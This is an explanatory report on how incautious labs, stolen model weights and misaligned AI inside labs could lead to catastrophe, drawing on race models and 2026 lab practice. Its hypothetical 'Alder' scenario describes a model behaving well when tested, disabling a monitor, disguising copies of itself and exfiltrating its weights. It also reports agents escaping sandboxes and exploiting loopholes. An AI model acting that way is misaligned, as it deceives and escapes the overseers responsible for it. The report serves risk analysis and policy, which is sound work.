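# How incautious labs, stolen model weights and misaligned AI inside a lab could each lead to catastrophe

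## What are the three routes, and what outcome do they share?

A small number of developers train the artificial intelligence (AI) models that can write, program, analyse images and carry out long tasks by themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, calls such systems general-purpose AI. The most capable of them could lead to extreme harm by three routes. A developer could take too little care with a dangerous model, an outsider could steal a model, or a model could pursue aims that nobody meant it to have while it works inside the company that built it. All three routes lead to much the same situation, in which a very capable AI is at work without adequate safeguards.

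### The basic terms

A lab is a company or state project that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The term doesn't cover organizations that only use these models, such as a hospital that buys a chatbot from a lab.

Training a model means adjusting a vast set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs its tasks well. The weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy can run the model and retrain it. A thief who copied the weights of a commercial chatbot, for instance, could run it on rented chips, and the lab could not switch that copy off. For this reason, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) give weights special attention in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, a study of how well the United States government could handle AI emergencies. Citing earlier security research, they note that weights are the product of the computing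 power, data and ideas that went into a model, and that a thief could sometimes use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

Safeguards are the training, testing, monitoring, access limits and security that keep a model from doing serious harm. A program that blocks questions to a chatbot about growing a pathogen is a safeguard, and so is a rule that only a few engineers may access the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for very advanced AI. The plan layers these measures, so that a user who persuades a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse still has to get past a monitor. Labs have added layers as their models improved. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models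 would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Many of these layers run on the lab's own computers, so a copy of the weights run elsewhere would lack them.

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers did not intend and would not accept. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system whose confident answers pass its overseers' checks even though it knows they are wrong. Here, "aims" and "knows" mean only that the system steers towards some result and uses the information it has to get there. They imply nothing about feelings. Labs cannot yet rule out misalignment. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that no company has a clear method for training models that reliably pursue the intended goals. Tests are less reassuring than they used to be, because models increasingly recognise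 when they are being tested and behave differently.

Internal deployment is a lab's use of its own models for its own work, often before any public release. In a typical case, an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) writes code for the lab's next model. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to a company figure that Pistillo and colleagues cite. An earlier Apollo Research primer, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), predicted that the next generation of internal systems would probably be more capable than anything on the market. Internal systems can also have wider access than public ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) gives the examples of reading private code, changing experimental code and launching training runs. Labs also often run internal "helpful-only" versions, which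 comply with any request.

Loss of control means that humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system, either temporarily or permanently. An agent that copied itself to computers its developer could not find, and kept running there, would be out of control even if it had done no damage yet. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish mere deviations from "bounded" and "strict" loss of control. Bounded loss of control could cause great damage, but people could still contain it, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is beyond containment. Bengio and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it "is either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition for emergency planning.

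### The shared outcome

Extreme harm means mass death, such as from a pandemic caused by an engineered pathogen, or a permanent loss of human control. Humans would have lost control permanently if AI systems held the data centres, factories and weapons that people would need to win back authority. This bar is higher than the one in some safety policies. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, offers one definition of catastrophic risk: a danger that could cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. A permanent loss of control need not kill most people. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* describes a range of results, from dystopian futures to the complete marginalisation of humanity, that nobody could reverse.

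An AI can do harm on this scale only if several conditions hold at once. It must be very capable, and its safeguards must be missing, broken or too weak. It also needs computing power, because model weights do nothing until chips run them, and a large operation takes many chips. Finally, it needs time to act before somebody notices and stops it. A stolen model without a data centre is much less dangerous, as is a rogue agent that the lab's staff discover within the hour.

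In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, the AI strategy writer Holden Karnofsky (2022) suggests that free access to the internet could be enough for a misaligned system to exploit security holes, copy itself until its effective population rivalled the human one, and manipulate people into acting for it. He pictures this ending in a large coalition of AI systems and humans, armed with advanced technology, that seeks to control the planet.

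Nobody has observed this outcome, and specialists disagree about how seriously to take it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, and on that basis argues for monitoring the abilities that would make them possible. Wasil and colleagues concede that their own AI takeover story seems quite unlikely as told, but they expect that a system able to automate AI research could devise a better plan. Their stated assumptions include that AI could greatly speed up AI research and that developers may be unable to control what goals an agent acquires. If all of their assumptions proved false, some of the threats would be considerably less likely.

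Some evidence points the other way. Pistillo and colleagues identify a first series of bounded loss-of-control incidents in 2026, all of which began in internal deployment. They also quote METR's judgement that agents inside labs plausibly have the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. Such incidents are evidence about whether safeguards will fail, but much weaker evidence about whether an AI could then hold out against a determined response from a lab or a government.

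### Two steps on every route

In all three routes, safeguards are absent or fail, and the unguarded system then does harm. People may direct the model to cause that harm, which Shah and colleagues call misuse, or the model may cause it in pursuit of its own unintended aims, which they call misalignment. Both can occur in the same case, since a thief who steals a model to use as a weapon may be unable to control it.

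The routes differ mainly in how the model ends up without safeguards. That difference also affects where the model runs afterwards and how much the lab is likely to know.

| Route | What happens to the safeguards | Where the unguarded model runs | What the lab is likely to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incautious lab | The lab's own people leave them out | On the lab's computers, its customers' or, if the lab publishes the weights, anyone's | That its precautions are thin, though perhaps not how dangerous the model is |
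| Weight theft | An outsider carries the model away from them | On the thief's computers | Possibly nothing, if the thief leaves no trace |
| Misaligned AI inside a lab | The AI gets round them | On the lab's computers, and later perhaps elsewhere | Very little, because the safeguards appear to work |

To tell an incautious lab from one with a misaligned AI inside it, it is more useful to look at what the lab did with the knowledge it had or could have had than at whether its safeguards failed. If failure were the test, every lab whose AI defeated a safeguard would count as incautious. A lab was incautious if it skipped its tests or overrode their results, but it had a misaligned AI inside it if its precautions matched the known danger and the model got past them anyway. A lab that publishes the weights of a dangerous model is also incautious. Nothing has been stolen, although strangers can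 then do whatever a thief could with the model.

### One model on all three routes

Suppose that a lab finishes training a model called Alder, which can find unknown security holes in common software, manage projects that last for weeks, and guide work in a virology laboratory. Training has also left it with a tendency to gather computing power and avoid shutdown during long tasks, whatever its instructions. The lab holds the only copy of the weights at first, but each of the three routes ends with many copies of Alder running on computers that nobody can reliably shut off. Those copies have enough processing power and time to cause mass death or to take lasting control of systems that people depend on.

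In the first version the lab is incautious. A rival is about to release a comparable model. The safety team asks for three months to test Alder on long tasks, but the managers allow a week, which is too short for the flaw to show. The lab then installs Alder on large customers' servers without monitoring, which would slow the service. Agents at several customers open accounts with cloud companies and start more copies of Alder there, which looks like ordinary business activity. By the time the lab recognises the pattern, these copies have broken into other data centres. The lab can switch off the machines it owns, but the copies elsewhere keep running.

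In the weight theft route, the lab is careful. It takes the three months, discovers the flaw, stops all use of Alder and keeps the weights on a guarded cluster while its researchers look for a fix. But a foreign intelligence service has recruited an engineer with access to that cluster, who smuggles out a copy of the weights. The service knows that Alder is powerful but has never seen the test results. It runs Alder in its own data centre to build better models and find ways into other countries' networks. Its officers look at the work Alder delivers and pay little attention to what else it does. Within weeks, Alder has placed copies of itself in the networks it was supposed to open, and the service has lost control of it.

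In the last version, Alder itself is misaligned, though the managers cut no corners and no outsider steals the weights. Alder behaves well whenever the circumstances suggest a test, so three months of testing reveal no problems. The lab puts it to work internally, under monitoring, with permission to edit code and start training runs. Among thousands of useful edits, Alder makes a few that stop the monitor from detecting certain kinds of network traffic. It starts extra copies of itself, labeled as a routine experiment, and these send the weights out of the lab in small pieces. The staff notice only that their projects are ahead of schedule. Soon copies of Alder are running on outside computers, as they were after the hasty release and after the theft.

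An emergency team that found those copies would face the same hard task whichever route had produced them. Wasil and colleagues write that weights cannot be "unreleased" once they have spread, and that a government might need the cooperation of everyone who holds a copy.

If Alder had no unintended aims, the version with the misaligned AI would end harmlessly. The incautious lab and the theft would still be dangerous, because a customer or a thief could order a perfectly obedient Alder to help make a weapon. Wasil and colleagues argue that even a foreign power that stole a model and installed proper safeguards could use it to attack other countries.

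### Where the comparison comes from

The idea of weighing these dangers together owes much to Karnofsky's *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022). He distinguishes the alignment problem, how to build AI systems that perform as intended, from what he calls the deployment problem, how and when to build and deploy powerful AI without knowing how safe it will be or how close others are to deploying their own. His imaginary lab, Magma, faces danger whether it acts or waits. All three routes are open, since Magma's own systems may be misaligned, less cautious developers may deploy dangerous systems, and Magma's weights may leak. He recommends strong internal security both to prevent the weights from leaking and to stop Magma's AI systems from exploiting security holes.

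Later policy papers treated these concerns as separate emergencies. Wasil and colleagues describe one scenario for loss of control and another for weight theft, both involving the same imaginary AI system. In the loss-of-control scenario, the company's leaders refuse their safety team's request to slow down, and the system becomes too capable for its overseers to control, so the story combines an incautious lab with a misaligned AI. In the theft scenario, the company has decided to pause, but a foreign power steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and the system again becomes too capable to control. In another scenario, a company publishes a model's weights, and users bypass the model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

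METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that tests just before public release come too late to guard against theft of a model's weights, misuse by the lab's own staff, or misaligned AI in internal use. A lab can end the dangers of public or internal use by stopping that use, but the danger of theft lasts as long as the lab keeps the weights.

Shah and colleagues sort risks by whether the user or the AI intends harm, because each calls for different defences. They warn that many real cases will involve both, such as a misaligned AI recruiting a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights.

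## Why would a lab take too little care, and how careful are labs now?

A lab may take too little care because its managers do not believe that their model could cause extreme harm. Other managers believe it could but hurry because a rival is close behind, or they test the model in good faith and misread the results. If a lab publishes its model's weights, any of these mistakes can become impossible to undo. The causes need different remedies, because evidence of danger may persuade a sceptic but does little to slow a lab that already accepts the danger and is racing.

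### Forms of incaution

A lab may take too little care because its managers doubt that AI could escape human control, and they can reasonably doubt it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* found such scenarios only weakly plausible, and a manager who agrees will see three months of testing as a waste of time. Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour could change that manager's mind, and Karnofsky wants careful labs to work on producing them. He also explains that the evidence may come late, because developers penalise the bad behaviour they notice, which may teach a model to behave well only where somebody could notice. A long record without incidents would then be little evidence that the model was safe.

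A lab in a race knows the danger and accepts it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an economic analysis of the race to build AI with general human-level abilities, points to several prominent safety researchers who resigned from leading labs in 2024, concerned that release dates were taking precedence over safety. Governments can reason the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable. A race would also encourage secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risk.

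It is harder to blame a lab for misjudging its tests. METR and the safety group Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal system in 2026 and found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The finding does not show that any agent did so, but staff who were reassured by clean monitoring records had less reason to be than they thought. Researchers also have no agreed standard for which results should stop a release, so a lab can interpret a worrying result hopefully. By the criterion set out earlier, an honest misjudgement counts as incaution only if the lab could have known better.

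A lab that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so it has to judge in advance what strangers will be able to do with the model in later years. Publication also has benefits, since outside researchers can examine the model and users do not depend on one company. Mistral in France and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China all release models this way. Whether a release is incautious depends on what the model can do.

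### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out how far teams will cut their precautions even when they understand the danger perfectly. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. It uses four quantities:

- Capability, c, is a team's skill at building AI. Chance sets it, with every value between 0 and a ceiling µ equally likely.
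- Safety level, s, is the amount of precaution that a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety).
- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds another team's success. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- The lead, Δ, is the gap in capability between the best team and the second best.

Precautions slow a team down, so each team's score is its capability c minus its level of precaution s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as planned with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams.

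Suppose that there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Once the leader has chosen a safety level s, the second team can stand aside or overtake. If it stands aside, the leader succeeds with probability s, and that success is worth 1 − e to the second team, so it can expect s(1 − e). To overtake, it has to make up the gap in capability by cutting its own precautions to just under s − Δ. Its own success is worth 1, so it can then expect about s − Δ. The second team stands aside as long as

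s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it picks the highest level that still keeps the second team out:

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues write this as s_top = Δ/e. They explain in words that, for the second team, the gain from winning would not outweigh the extra risk, but they do not write out the comparison.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster. It would like to be safer, but its rival would then gain by overtaking it. If the leader chose s = 0.6, for instance, the second team could overtake with a safety level of just under 0.4, for an expected payoff of about 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it stood aside. If the lead doubled to 0.4, or enmity halved to 0.25, the leader would choose s = 0.8 and the risk would fall to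 20%. With enmity still at 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.5 or more takes every precaution.

The number of teams matters because the second most capable team tends to be closer to the leader when there are more teams. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the model's average risk is about 42% for two teams that know each other's capability and about 67% for five. If the two teams each knew only their own capability, the average risk would be about 56%. If they knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, neither would cut its precautions at all. Knowing nothing is never more dangerous in this model than having either kind of knowledge, but whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on µ and e.

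Today's labs are close to the case in which everyone knows how capable each lab is, because outsiders publish test scores for each new model. In November 2026 the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Taken literally, the formula implies that two equally capable labs would take no precautions. Real labs take some, so the formula must leave out things that matter.

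Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several of these simplifications. Real teams may have only a rough idea of each other's capability, may dislike some rivals more than others, and may be unsure how safe their own precautions make them. A real race also unfolds over time, but each team in the model makes a single choice. It cannot wait, catch up, strike a deal or steal a rival's work, and its safety research does nothing for the others. The model also leaves out customers who pay for reliable products, staff who might resign and governments that might step in. It is better evidence of whether a larger lead, more enmity or more teams would raise or lower risk than of how large any risk is.

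### Races that take time

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three labs that divide their computing power among customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. The race starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Danger accumulates month by month, and so does the safety knowledge that reduces it. Delay can lower the total risk because labs reach each level of capability knowing more about how to control it.

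In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same research share for all of them, chosen to serve their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. If the labs kept racing but each had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the usual share, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%.

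Labs hurry because each counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds, and because each wants the commercial prize for arriving early. Gan finds that removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it second closes less of the gap. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

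These figures describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of the contest until racing labs would choose the speed he had assumed. No strength of contest would lead them to choose that speed if the whole period lasts less than about 13 months or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. The benefit of delay also assumes that safety knowledge keeps growing. If it did not, going slower would mostly mean living longer with dangerous systems.

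*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the bleaker result that players deploy early however large the catastrophe would be. The catastrophe would strike both players whoever deployed first, so it cancels out when each player compares deploying early with waiting. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, fear of disaster restrains the second team, because that team can overtake the leader only by taking a larger risk than the leader would have taken. A lab's caution therefore depends a good deal on whether it thinks its own haste adds to the danger or only changes which lab causes it.

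### Action risk and inaction risk

Magma, the imaginary lab in Karnofsky's analysis, leads such a race. It has good reason to expect that within a year it could build AI systems powerful enough to transform science and technology. It has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable.

"Action risk" is the danger from Magma's own systems. Magma might train them to make money or cure cancer but unwittingly give them some other aim, which they would pursue by disempowering people once they found a way. "Inaction risk" is the danger that, if Magma decides not to build such powerful systems, another developer deploys one that is just as dangerous. That developer may well be less careful than Magma, since it chose to go ahead when Magma did not.

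To lower the risk by deploying first, Magma has to be able to contain its rival as well as be safer than it. Suppose, for illustration, that Magma's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's has a 30% chance. If Magma's deployment reliably stops the rival, going first lowers the risk from 30% to 10%. If the rival deploys anyway, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.9 × 0.7), or 37%, assuming that the two are independent.

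Karnofsky therefore gives most of his attention to containment. Safe systems in wide use could find and patch security holes before misaligned ones exploited them. They could also speed up alignment research, which Magma could share with its competitors, and help governments detect dangerous projects. This works only if the safe systems, together with the people and resources behind them, are at least as powerful as the unsafe ones. Until then, Magma should protect its weights, keep working on alignment and try to make deals with other labs, including mergers. He can imagine a lab deploying a system that might be misaligned because others are about to deploy worse ones, but only as a last resort.

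But every lab can make this argument about itself. Each knows its own precautions better than its rivals', and each stands to gain money and prestige if it concludes that it should go first. If all labs reason this way, they create the race that each uses as its excuse. Karnofsky concedes much of this. He notes that a developer could easily persuade itself that its systems are safer than others', and he wants a high bar for acting on that belief.

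Careless rivals are still a real danger, whatever motives labs have for exaggerating it. But the objection shows that a lab should not be the one to judge whether its own systems are safer. Outside evaluators can check that. A lab that sincerely worries about careless rivals would also have to let a rival go first if the rival's system tested better. It should welcome a rule that binds every lab, because such a rule would remove its reason to hurry. Gan's model gives labs some support on this point. When one lab slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so its restraint achieves much less than a common rule would.

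Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the assumption that a careful developer can race and stay careful. In their simple model, a developer is safe as long as the AI it has built is less capable than the most capable AI it could handle safely, which they call its "safety range". Safety research extends this range, and the developer uses risk evaluations to find out how close it is to the limit. Racing leaves less time for research at each level of capability. It also makes evaluations much less useful, because a warning helps only if the developer is free to stop. On this account, a lab that races to keep the technology in careful hands becomes less careful itself, which weakens its reason for racing.

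### What labs did in 2026

Anthropic wrote a form of the inaction argument into its rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to how dangerous the company's models have become, and earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the race model, too, a leader takes more care when the next team is further behind.

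The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a review of company practice by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own as they approached danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, which the reviewers called a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put anything durable in its place. One defence of the change is that a pledge no lab would keep under pressure gives false comfort. But a condition about competitors is easy to satisfy when the leading labs are level, and it constrains a lab very little if that lab decides whether the condition has been met.

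Labs paused some work in 2026, usually after something had gone wrong. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI halted part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it recounted in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

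OpenAI stopped again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it suspended both the training and the internal use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause the company had teams of agents try to break out of their closed test environments. The agents found unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed on 1 October. It said that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

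That assurance comes from the company itself. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research published their own review on 22 October, the day before OpenAI announced that training had resumed. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness affecting the safeguards on its production systems, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

The year's strongest case of restraint concerned GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said that OpenAI had shelved the model after it did not reliably stay within the scope its users authorised. OpenAI appears to have acted on an unwelcome test result before the public was harmed. The commercial cost was probably modest, however, because GPT-6.2 Astra was out by November. All of these stops lasted weeks or a couple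 of months, so none shows what a lab would do if caution meant letting a rival pull ahead for a year.

Some lab leaders say they want a slower race. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside the labs, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to hosting the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment.

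There has been some progress since October. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that by early December OpenAI had announced it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluators. OpenAI had also published a measure of how well its underlying models predict text, and suggested that such figures could help the industry follow and pace its own progress. Amodei had written a second part to his essay, with five elements he wants in legislation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has given the developers of the most capable models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

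None of these steps yet limits how fast labs develop AI. In November alone, Zvi noted new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic's stock market listing. Karnofsky warned that shareholders could sue a standard corporation for holding back a profitable but dangerous product, and he urged labs to build governance that could withstand such pressure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors more freedom to hold back such a product, but a listing still adds owners who would lose money from a long delay.

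### How outsiders grade the labs

The most detailed independent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies from A to F in six areas. It came out in July, and the institute still listed it as the current edition at the start of December. The table gives the overall grades and the grades for two of the areas most relevant to extreme harm.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
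|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

Only Meta's overall grade improved, while four companies' grades fell. Even the leading companies do worst on existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds people. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* quotes the report as calling these efforts "entirely inadequate". The companies with the best general practice are therefore not much better prepared for the catastrophe that all three routes could lead to.

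Seven researchers and governance experts set the grades, using public documents and whatever the companies chose to tell them. NDTV reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so their grades may partly reflect the lack of a response. Mistral objected that the framework does not suit its approach of publishing models that users can modify. The index measures what companies have written, disclosed and organised, so it cannot show whether their safeguards would stop a determined user or a misaligned model.

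Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tests the models themselves. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, measures among other things how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of all, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google DeepMind ranks third in the company grades despite Flash's high rate, so a lab's general practice is evidently a poor guide to how each of its models behaves.

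### How long a leader's caution protects anyone

Leading labs' caution protects the public only until others can build equally capable models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that in 2026 the best open-weight models trail the best models overall by about four months. If a leading lab found in January that its new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and withheld the model, anyone might be able to download a similarly capable one by May.

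Four months is long enough to patch a good deal of software or warn governments, but too short for much else. The three months of tests that Alder's safety team asked for would use up most of it, and the common pace in Gan's model would add more than four years. The four-month estimate only compares models that outsiders can test, so it misses any extra lead a lab has in systems it uses internally. It also describes general ability, and a particular dangerous skill may spread sooner or later than the average.

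Some safety researchers nevertheless regard loss of control as mainly a problem for the leading labs. They argue that these labs will have the most capable systems first, and so will see the first serious signs of trouble. On this view, the labs can then warn the world, and that warning will stop others from publishing models with the same flaw. Meanwhile, the leading labs' systems, which will be better controlled and run on far more chips, can defend against any AI that escapes elsewhere.

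Each step in that argument can fail. A lab that competes for customers has reasons to keep quiet about a frightening result, and without an agreed standard it can dismiss the result as ambiguous. Other developers may keep publishing model weights after a warning, and a single capable open-weight model is enough to give everyone access to the dangerous capability. Weights can also leak. In 2023, soon after Meta began sharing its Llama model with selected researchers, somebody posted it online for anyone to download.

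Governments would find it hard to fill the gap. A ban in one country would move the work to another, so an effective rule would need the support of every major power, perhaps within a few months of the first warning. Enforcement would be harder still, because people can copy weights as easily as films, and decades of anti-piracy law have not kept films off the internet. Enforcement strict enough to work might need surveillance that few democracies would accept.

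The case for defence is stronger than the case for prevention. A misaligned open-weight model on a few rented machines lacks the computing power that large-scale harm usually requires, and it would face well-resourced opponents of similar or greater ability. Karnofsky similarly hopes that safe systems can contain unsafe ones. This argument is strongest in fields such as software security, where defenders can use the same abilities as attackers. It is weaker for engineered pathogens, because one successful attacker could do enormous damage before anyone made a vaccine.

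Early measurements suggest that open-weight models are also easier to turn against their users. In the Gray Swan tests that iAfrica describes, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that a model was processing and had up to 15 attempts. They compromised Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Those were the lowest and highest rates, and some closed models did badly on other tests. But a developer can add a monitor to a closed model after release, which isn't possible for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

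Openness could, in theory, slow the race between labs. In Gan's model, labs slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their capability findings at once, because no lab can get ahead and each bears all the danger that its research adds. Information does harm in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but there the teams learn who is ahead while the lead remains. Gan accepts that real releases fall short of his ideal. They come late, labs keep some of their research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever the labs publish. A lab that releases its model weights four months behind the leaders does little to reduce the contest between them.

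## How could model weights be stolen, and how well are they protected?

A lab that never publishes its weights still has to stop others from copying them. Labs and their critics mostly discuss this danger in terms the research organisation RAND introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report catalogues ways of stealing weights and describes five levels of protection, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before.

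### Why weights are worth stealing and hard to lock away

Stealing a model is far cheaper than building one. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, models that newer ones have long since overtaken. Besides the weights, a thief needs only chips to run the model and its architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. The estimated cost of running a model in 2024 was less than half a cent for about 750 words, and the weights themselves may reveal the architecture.

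Research methods are also worth stealing, but a lab has a better chance of protecting its weights. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many colleagues need to know it. Weights are far too large to memorize. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) notes that the largest models now have trillions of parameters and take up terabytes of storage. Most staff also don't need the weights file itself, because they can do their work by sending requests to the model.

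Weights are hard to protect because chips have to read them to produce each word, so copies must sit on machines in constant use, many of which serve customers over the internet. Encryption protects a stored copy, but the chips normally have to work on the decrypted numbers.

RAND lists five settings where a lab must protect its weights: training, research, internal deployment, public deployment, and installations that other organisations run on their own premises. Each has its own staff and software, and a thief needs to breach only the least secure one. Some copies have had even less protection. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, though she expected labs to end the practice.

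### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND compiled 38 methods of attack with the help of 32 experts it interviewed, including government security officials, security staff at leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. It included a method if someone had demonstrably used it against a real system, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched that it had been used in cases that remain secret. Attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 in practice, though not necessarily against AI labs.

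| Group | Methods | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised code | 4 | Exploits flaws in the lab's software, including some that its makers don't know about |
| Credentials | 4 | Obtains passwords or keys, or widens the access they give |
| Access control | 4 | Undermines the system that decides who may get in |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finds a badly configured system or a less protected copy |
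| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploits machine-learning software, or imitates the model by studying its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdrops, or reaches computers that have no internet connection |
| Physical access | 7 | Gets to the machines in person, by stealth or by force |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromises a company whose products or services the lab uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, extorts or plants members of staff |

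A lab that is weak against one group cannot make up for it by being strong against another. Flawless software would not have helped Alder's careful developer, whose engineer smuggled the weights out for a foreign intelligence service. The experts agreed that insiders are a serious danger, and they largely agreed about ordinary hacking. Their views on break-ins, supply-chain attacks and espionage varied widely, partly because only a few kinds of attacker use these methods.

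RAND also had the experts rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method would be for different attackers against an average technology company with basic protection. They rated eight methods as probably infeasible for amateurs and criminals but feasible for states. A lab that plans only for criminals may overlook those eight.

The ratings may also be too low. States have sometimes used a new kind of attack for years before anyone else discovered it, and once they have paid to develop a tool, reusing it costs little. RAND's estimates also assume that the attacker is a foreign power working in secret. A lab would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own country's intelligence services if they were willing to use force at home.

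### Five attackers and five levels of security

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, each with all the abilities of the class below. The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so one intelligence agency might mount a routine OC4 operation against one target and an OC5 operation against another. Each security level should stop the class of attacker with the same number.

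| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical examples | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
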